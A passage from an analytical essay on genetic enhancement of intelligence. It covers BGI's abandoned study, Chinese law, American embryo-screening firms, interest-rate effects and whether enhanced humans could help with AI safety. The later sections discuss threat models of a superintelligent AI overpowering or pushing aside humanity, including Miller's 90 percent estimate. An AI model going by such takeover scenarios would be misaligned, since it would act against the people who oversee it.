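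The benefits would also be delayed. A child selected this year will not do research for about 25 years, and at a discount rate of 3 percent, that delay cuts the benefit's present value by more than half. Rivals would also have time to respond. A program big enough to move a large country's average would need millions of IVF cycles a year, which no government could hide. A rival that copied it within five years would be at most five years' worth of children behind. Quick copying shrinks both A and L. It also lets two states that prefer restraint hold each other to it without a world body, because each can threaten to respond. Miller is right that no such body exists, but his argument also requires a head start that is large and hard to make up. Laboratory-grown eggs might provide one if they allowed gains of several tens of points.

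### The BGI project

In 2013 many people thought that China had already started. BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, was the largest gene-sequencing facility in the world, and its Cognitive Genomics group was looking for the genetic basis of high intelligence. The idea came from abroad. Hsu told Hanania that he wrote to BGI's leaders while on sabbatical in Taiwan, and that they agreed to read the DNA of very intelligent people if his team could find them. Work began around 2010. Zhao Bowen, a 20-year-old high-school dropout, headed the laboratory, according to the Wall Street Journal's *A Genetic Code for Genius?* (2013). Robert Plomin, a psychologist at King's College London who had studied the inheritance of IQ for decades, supplied many of the samples. Shanks (2013) reported in *"Genius Genes" to be Named in Three Months, Says Chinese "Wunderkind"* that BGI paid half the cost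 and that the Shenzhen government contributed heavily.

The method was to compare the DNA of very clever people with that of several thousand people picked at random, and look for variants more common in the first group. Hsu told *Nature News* (2013) that one exceptional person provides about ten times the statistical power of a random one. His team recruited people at least three standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 145. *Nature News* reported a sample of 1,600, Hsu spoke of 2,000 volunteers in Muehlhauser's *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*, and Shanks gave 2,200. Hsu listed drug discovery, genetic engineering and the study of human evolution as possible applications, but said his main interest was intellectual.

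In February 2013 Zhao promised data within three months, but the team never finished the study. BGI did sequence the volunteers who had sent in samples by about September 2012, according to an update quoted in *Have any of their participants, on LW or elsewhere, received their data?*. It then bought Complete Genomics, an American maker of sequencing technology, and fell out with its main supplier, Illumina. It was also under pressure to make a profit and turned to prenatal blood tests for conditions such as Down syndrome. The samples stayed in Shenzhen, and Hsu recalled that BGI told his team it could no longer afford the promised sequencing.

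Hsu thinks a completed project would have been the first to find variants associated with intelligence. Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had told *Nature News* that the team was almost certainly wrong to expect much useful data. *A Genome-Wide Association Study for Extremely High Intelligence* (Delilah Zabaneh, Plomin and colleagues, 2018) later gave both views some support. It compared 1,238 people with an average IQ of about 170 with 8,172 others. A score built from the results predicted ordinary differences in intelligence about as well as scores from much larger studies of the time. But the only variants that passed the usual threshold, three in a single gene, did not replicate in other data.

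### Geoffrey Miller's essay and the press

The best-known warning about the project came from Geoffrey Miller (2013), an evolutionary psychologist who had given BGI his own DNA. In *Chinese Eugenics*, he wrote that for over three decades China had run a eugenics program bigger and more effective than any other country's. He counted the one-child policy, a 1995 law on maternal health and even the growth of higher education as parts of the program. He thought BGI's results might let Chinese families raise their children's IQ by 5 to 15 points a generation, and that after a couple of generations "it would be game over for Western global competitiveness". The 5 to 15 points were the typical difference between one couple's children, not the gain over an average embryo. Unlike James D. Miller, who had imagined what a state might do, Geoffrey Miller was describing something he believed was under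 way. He also hoped that China would succeed, and worried mainly that the West would react with a moral panic instead of learning from it.

The press went further. *Vice* interviewed Geoffrey Miller under the headline "China is Engineering Genius Babies" and described the study as a state-endorsed genetic-engineering project, which Hsu called "nuts". Shenzhen had put in money, so "state-endorsed" had some basis, but nobody in the project was engineering babies. Gizmodo's *Is China selectively breeding a new generation of genius babies?* spread the story. Hsu pointed out in notes on the *Nature News* article that most of the DNA came from US citizens. Kuhn added in *OMG evil Chinese eugenics!!!* that about two thirds of the core team were American and that the West could use the results too. In *Those genius Chinese babies*, Razib Khan complained that every public mention of the project "blows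 up into extreme hyperbole", though Hsu was often much more modest. Khan expected affluent Chinese parents to screen for serious single mutations long before they screened for intelligence.

The 1995 law was real and harsh. It allowed people with a serious hereditary disease to marry only if they agreed to long-term contraception or sterilization. But it targeted disease, not IQ, and Sinosplice's *China and Eugenics* (2007) noted that China had stopped requiring the premarital medical examinations in 2003, ten years before Geoffrey Miller's essay.

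Hsu says his team asked to read the DNA of the pupils who represent China in science and mathematics Olympiads, and the Ministry of Education refused, even if the parents consented. The refusal is the strongest evidence in his account that the Chinese government was not trying to breed geniuses.

### Chinese law and American customers

China has since tightened its rules on editing. When He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos in 2018, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, at first hailed a "splendid triumph", according to Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* in The New Atlantis. A Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison the following year. Health ministry rules had banned such pregnancies since 2003 but carried weak penalties. An amendment to China's Criminal Law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant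 an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The science ministry's 2024 ethical guidelines also ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

China's 2003 rules let clinics screen embryos for genetic disease but forbid them to select a child's sex without a medical reason. The rules also reserve IVF for couples with a medical need, so a healthy couple has no obvious legal way to use it to have a smarter child. Demand may well exist, since Hsu finds Chinese couples much more open to embryo selection than Westerners, whether he meets them in New York, Singapore or Beijing.

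Drexel still expects a genetics race with China. He points to the country's large collections of DNA, a plan to "improve the quality of the birth population", and a 2019 experiment that put a human brain-development gene into monkeys. These are fair reasons to watch China. He also cites BGI's intelligence study but doesn't mention that BGI abandoned it. Nothing on his list is a program to raise children's IQ.

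The companies that openly sell intelligence screening are American. Live Science (2026) named Nucleus and Herasight, and noted that most Americans cannot afford the service because a single IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars. The screening itself can cost as much as $50,000, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Herasight has a cheaper health-only product, but a commenter on *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* complained that it leaves out IQ. In May 2026 the screening companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, resulting in dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. That is at most about one in ten thousand of the roughly 3.6 million babies Americans have each year.

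Few of these customers seem to be competing with other parents. A Las Vegas accountant told Michigan Public that he wanted to avoid passing on his type 1 diabetes. A Canadian client of Herasight mainly wanted to reduce the risk of Alzheimer's disease, though he and his wife also hoped for the smartest children possible. Neither mentioned other people's children. That may only be because embryo selection is still too rare, at one baby in ten thousand, to make parents feel left behind.

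American investors are also paying for research on embryo editing. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reported that Columbia University researchers had edited early embryos in 2026 with far less chromosome damage than older methods, and that Nucleus's chief clinical officer was a co-author. Miller wrote that a few parents anywhere could start the process, and the few who have started are mostly customers of American companies. So his forecast about parents looks more accurate than his forecast about states, in which China moves first and frightens America into following.

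### Would clever children serve the state?

Leah Libresco's objection that clever children may not want power bears on what a state would get for its money. She compared such children to Ferdinand, the bull in a children's story who would rather smell flowers than fight. In The Latecomer's *The Future of Intelligence*, Hsu similarly imagined people so smart that they would spend their lives on quantum gravity and the more abstract parts of mathematics, and have neither many children nor a trillion-dollar company.

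The best reply is that a country would have many more very clever people. If its average rose by 15 points, the share of its people above 145 would grow about seventeenfold. Even if they were only half as likely as today's equally clever people to take up work that the government values, the country would still have more than eight times as many doing it. Miller also expected clinics to edit in a stronger work ethic eventually, though people could just as well apply it to pure mathematics.

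Emigration seems a bigger problem for the state. Hsu said that China's best science students consider going to America for a doctorate, after which they can work in either country. A government could pay for a generation of brilliant children, and its rival could then employ some of them. Hsu expects fewer to leave permanently in the future, but the possibility that they will leave reduces A, the advantage of enhancing alone.

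### Forced and chosen eugenics

Miller uses the word eugenics freely, and many historians think it fits. Emily Merchant, a historian of science, argued in UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics* that embryo screening for intelligence continues an old American habit of blaming poverty and racial inequality on inborn ability. The physicist William Shockley, for instance, wanted to pay people to be sterilized, and to pay more to those with lower IQs. Merchant says the evidence suggests the screening doesn't work, though recent comparisons of siblings make it hard to maintain that there is no average gain. Her main worry, whether or not screening works, is that parents will invest in their own children's DNA at the expense of public spending that would help everybody.

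If the screening works well, it could widen inequality. Hsu himself fears a "breakaway elite", and recalled a time when English aristocrats were much taller than their servants because they had eaten better as children. He has suggested subsidized screening as a remedy, much as Miller predicted liberals would. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, worries about the children, whose parents may feel they paid for a clever child and did not get one.

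Defenders of embryo selection usually answer that the old eugenics was evil because it was forced. Kian Sadeghi, the head of Nucleus, told Michigan Public that his customers want "a better version of themselves" rather than a superbaby. The defense that parents choose freely does not apply to Miller's 2007 scenario, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, in which China forces the students with the best genetic scores to give sperm or eggs. This would be a serious assault on the women, because egg collection involves hormone injections and surgery. The state, not the parents, would then decide which embryos to use.

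The parents in Miller's 2016 article are free to refuse enhancement, but they face pressure to accept it because their child would compete against enhanced classmates. This is a stronger version of the pressure that already leads families to pay for tutors. It seems wrong to say these parents are forced, but their choice is less free than the companies' advertising implies. A subsidy would make enhancement cheaper without making it easier to decline.

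Rivalry between countries could turn voluntary eugenics into the coercive kind. Miller predicted in 2014 that the United States would embark on an "anything goes effort" if it faced a generation of Chinese prodigies, and a government that frightened might not leave the decision to parents. Hsu told Muehlhauser that each society should decide for itself, for example democratically, whether to allow genetic engineering. The Latecomer's interviewer objected that a group which enhances may outcompete those that refrain. Hsu answered that the hope was to spread as much information as possible and then vote. But a country that voted no would face heavy pressure to reconsider if its rival went ahead and the gains were as large as Miller expects.

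## Interest rates, scientific progress and superintelligence

An embryo that parents select today will take about two decades to become a working adult. Miller accepted this in his 2016 article for Business Insider India, but he argued that enhancement would affect the economy long before then, because real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise as soon as people expected a much smarter generation. The delay matters even more for his claims about AI. He thought that smarter people would bring superintelligence sooner and might also make it safe, but AI may become superintelligent before those people grow up.

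### How expectations could raise interest rates

Miller expected gains in intelligence to raise interest rates because governments and firms would borrow more and households would save less. Governments limit their borrowing because they fear burdening later generations and alarming their lenders, and the prospect of smarter, richer taxpayers would ease both fears. Firms would invest more in equipment and buildings, which are worth more when skilled people use them. They would also spend more on real estate and intellectual property, which gain value as a society gets richer. Households would save less because many Americans save out of doubt that Social Security, the public pension system, will survive, and a much richer country could easily afford it.

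The household part of this argument is standard economics, which textbooks summarize in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is impatience, the return people want for waiting, and θ measures how much people dislike having little in one period and plenty in another. Someone who expects to be rich later will value an extra dollar less then than now, and so will lend only at a higher rate. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 4 percent. Growth of 4 percent raises it to 7 percent.

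In Miller's scenario, though, growth speeds up only after about twenty years. The rate on a long loan depends on average growth over the life of the loan, so a ten-year bond sold today would mature before growth changed. The first column of rates below assumes that growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent in year 20. The second, more realistic column assumes that growth climbs evenly from year 20, because enhanced people would join the workforce one birth year at a time. Growth then reaches 4 percent only after another 45 years, when the last of the older workers have retired.

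| Length of loan | Growth jumps in year 20 | Growth climbs from year 20 to year 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 years | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30 years | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50 years | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Miller seems right that some rates would move at once, but only long-term rates would, and on the more realistic path even the 30-year rate would barely change. Short-term rates would drift up later. If households spent more and saved less, firms would have less capital to work with, and the return on it would rise. Miller's point about equipment is the weakest part of the argument. Land and buildings are better examples, because most machines bought today will have worn out before the first enhanced worker can use them.

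Raising growth by two percentage points would also require the workforce's average IQ to rise by 18 points, according to Jones and Schneider's estimate of how national IQ relates to growth, which probably overstates the effect. If a country reached Danish levels of IVF and every couple using it used the best polygenic scores available in 2026 to select embryos, average IQ would rise by about half a point. That would eventually raise growth by 0.06 of a percentage point and the real interest rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

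### What bond markets show about AI

Nobody can test the prediction on embryo selection yet, but economists have applied the same reasoning to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered an AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real interest rates, because people have little reason to save if they will soon be extremely rich, and none if they will soon be dead. In an earlier blog version, Chow and colleagues assumed a 45 percent chance of such an AI by 2043, and a 15 percent chance that it would cause extinction if it came. Their model then gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if no such AI was expected. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was further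 away than many researchers believed or investors were making an enormous mistake.

This depends on whether growth raises rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, both in inflation-linked bonds and in forecasters' surveys covering 89 countries. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth would matter, at least for enhancement. The formula should work fairly well if brilliant scientists mainly made today's goods cheaper, but if they added twenty healthy years to people's lives, people would have a new reason to save.

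Real rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range. He thought the central bank's fight against inflation probably explained the increase. He also said that growth of 5 percent, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect from interest rates. The method can rule out an imminent explosion in growth, but Miller's scenario of a smarter workforce is much too gradual for it to detect.

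Central bankers have repeated Miller's argument with AI in place of children. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2026 that AI would push rates up because firms would invest heavily to use it and households expecting higher lifetime earnings would save less. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tested Barr's view. Estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate in an economy free of temporary shocks, had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the three-day windows around AI releases, however, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of it.

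Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found much the same when they studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. On the simplest model, the releases led investors to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But yields might also have fallen because AI is making the rich richer, and the rich save a large share of what they get.

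Another possible explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that when the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax and spends only a little more. This counts against part of Miller's argument. He wrote that a smarter tax base would make lenders less worried about repayment. Less worried lenders accept lower interest rates, so his account of governments implies both upward and downward pressure on rates, and he mentioned only one of them.

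The 30-year Treasury yield, before subtracting inflation, was 5.295 percent on November 23, 2026, about 0.6 percentage points higher than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blamed budget deficits, noting that yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply that month. Miller predicted that rates would rise as soon as markets priced in embryo selection. Rates did rise, but this doesn't confirm his prediction, because the likely effect of embryo selection is far smaller than yields' ordinary weekly movement.

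### Smarter people and faster AI

In a 2014 article on harmful mutations, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Miller suggested that removing them "might offer a shortcut to the Singularity". Stephen Hsu described how this might work in *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, published in Nautilus. He noted that a few extraordinary minds, such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, led the computer revolution. Smarter people would design better machine-learning methods, which would find the genes that matter for intelligence and so make the next generation smarter still. Hsu very roughly estimated that improving every relevant variant could produce an IQ of over 1,000, though no test could meaningfully measure such a score.

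The loop resembles the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine smart enough to design machines builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. A commenter in *SRG 4* replaced the machine in that argument with an "ultraintelligent person" and asked whether it still worked. One reply was that even someone much smarter than von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because learning takes time. The wait for each generation seems a bigger problem, since a laboratory can train an improved AI model within months, while an improved human needs more than twenty years to grow up and start doing research. Hsu expected embryo editing for intelligence to have begun by 2050, so the children would start contributing in the 2070s.

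If enhanced people arrived in time, they would probably speed up AI. Miller thought they could also make it safer. When he shared the 2014 article on LessWrong, he wrote that the best way to create friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that is safe and good for people, might be to engineer "super-genius" into a few children first. But the same talents are useful for making AI more powerful, so the effect on safety depends on whether they would speed up that work more than work on making AI safe.

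Suppose that building a superintelligence would take 20 more years and learning to make one safe would take 30. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, the superintelligence would be ready in 10 years and the safety methods in 15, which is still too late. If they doubled the speed of safety work but made building the superintelligence only a quarter faster, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the safety methods would be ready in 15 years and the superintelligence in 16. In this example, enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up building the superintelligence. The enhanced researchers would also have to be at work today, because children conceived today would start their careers in 20 years, when the superintelligence would be finished without their help.

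Miller's book contains a reason to expect the opposite bias. Hanson credited him with the argument that private firms will do too little to prevent the destruction of the world, because prevention is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Firms can sell a more capable AI, so they will pay clever people to build one. Without public money for prevention or strong convictions, most enhanced researchers would presumably take those jobs.

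*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would favor AI safety. His strongest argument is that people who want a more powerful AI can build one, watch it fail and try again, while people who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, since a bad one could kill everybody. The second group has to work out the answer in advance, so extra brainpower should help them more. This seems right, but researchers also learn a great deal about safety through trial and error, by testing models that are too weak to be catastrophic.

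Miller also uses a reversal test, a device for exposing bias toward the status quo. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The argument depends almost entirely on the first claim, which is less obvious than he makes it sound. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, other dangers might get worse, but AI research would surely slow down a lot, and he regards AI as the main danger.

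Benson-Tilsen also argues that smarter leaders of AI companies would find it harder to ignore the danger, and that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. He concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He adds that if society steers its best minds into dangerous work, fixing that is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but the same society would be steering the extra brainpower before anyone had fixed the problem.

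### A few geniuses against everyone else

Miller proposed engineering only a few children, but a passage in his book suggests that a few would not be enough. The passage, which Hanson quoted in his 2012 review, explains Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover by a single AI. It describes James Bond villains who develop superweapons on a private island, which is absurd because a small team can't out-invent all the world's other weapons makers. Miller wrote that an AI would similarly have to win a race against all of mankind by a huge margin. He thought that a smart enough AI could do this, but that one only slightly smarter than von Neumann had no hope of it.

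Miller thought a slightly superhuman AI would lose the race to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. A few engineered geniuses who tried to win that race in secret would be in a weaker position than the AI, because nobody can copy them or run them faster, and they need sleep.

A small group of enhanced people would have much better prospects as part of the research community. Von Neumann didn't outpace the rest of mankind either, but his ideas spread because thousands of other people used them. The group could make a real difference by publishing one important idea about safety. It would still need the AI companies to adopt the idea, and could not force them to through brilliance alone. The passage is therefore a reason to enhance many people rather than a few, although enhancing many takes longer.

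### Miller's verdict in 2024

Miller looked back on his predictions in an episode of Razib Khan's podcast released on February 23, 2024 (Khan, 2024). According to the episode notes, Miller was satisfied with what he had written about computing and strongly endorsed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. He was disappointed by biology, and he and Khan discussed whether the science or the politics and ethics were to blame.

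Miller expected 10 to 20 years of remarkable economic progress, with people changing careers every five years or so as AI took over their jobs, and then nearly godlike AI around 2050. He gave a 10 percent chance that Kurzweil was right and people would become immortal, and a 90 percent chance that AI would push humanity aside and consume the available resources. Bond investors plainly don't share this view, since they would demand roughly 8 extra percentage points of interest a year if they expected a 90 percent chance that their bonds would be worthless within 30 years.

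These dates leave very little time for enhanced children to grow up. A child from an embryo transferred in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and turn three in 2030 and 22 in 2049. Even if clinics could have removed every harmful mutation when Miller proposed it in 2014, the first children would be about 15 in 2030.

Progress in AI has made the problem worse. By late 2026 AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a better than even chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work. If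 he is even roughly right, machines will start doing the research that Miller wanted the children to do while the children are still toddlers.

The bond market provides the best reason to doubt that explosive growth is near. Halperin reads interest rates as a sign that investors don't expect it in the next ten years, or perhaps even twenty, though he thinks it quite possible in the long run. If investors are right, children born now could still grow up in time to contribute.

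### Enhancement as a response to AI risk

Some people still back enhancement because of AI. Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to make AI safe. According to Mother Jones, he concluded that he was not clever enough to do it and that probably nobody alive is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build the case for editing embryos. He sees about a 20 percent chance that an AGI will have turned against humanity by 2050, which he thinks leaves time for a smarter generation.

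The essay "How to Make Superbabies", whose opening the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced, makes stronger claims about the biology. It argues that scientists could already create children capable of Nobel-worthy research if they had a safe and reliable way to edit embryos. That is a big condition, since no such method exists. The essay also claims that the scientific establishment avoids the subject.

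A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that an enhanced child will not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, while AGI might arrive within 15. The essay answered that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still noticeably reduce the risk over a horizon of 40 or 50 years. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that enhanced people are certain to solve the problem once they arrive, and that an effort today brings them in 2060 instead of 2070. If the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 20 percent and the annual risk is constant throughout, arriving ten years earlier raises the chance of survival by about 6.5 percentage points. With Miller's estimate of 90 percent, the gain is about 2.4 points, because there is only a 4 percent chance that anyone survives to 2060.

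Benson-Tilsen wants to delay AGI rather than hope that enhancement arrives first. His project's funding page, *Human intelligence amplification Berkeley Genomics Project*, describes delaying AGI until people can make it safe as the only hope. He told Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) that society should stop and stigmatize AGI development, as he would do with research that makes viruses more dangerous. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* acknowledges that enhancement "may take longer than AGI".

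The delay to AI would have to last 35 years or more, through several changes of government in every major country. Even if clinics could produce large gains by 2035, which looks optimistic, the first children would turn 25 in about 2061 and would then need time to do the work. A world that could manage such a delay would already have solved much of the political problem. Enhancement might still be worth having, because a ban that long could break down at any time and safe AI would remove the need for it, but enhancement can't replace the ban. Money is also short. In *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he was living off his savings and that, if the project failed, most likely nothing especially useful would happen.

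Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In a 2023 essay, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who later founded Bootstrap Bio, proposed editing the genes of adults. They argued that everyone's life might depend on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians, so making them smarter could help within years. Editing an adult is harder than editing an embryo, where one edited cell can pass its changes to all the others. In an adult, the editing tool would have to reach billions of brain cells and make many changes in each without damaging them. Some of the relevant genes probably act mostly while the brain is developing, so changing them in a forty-year-old may do nothing.
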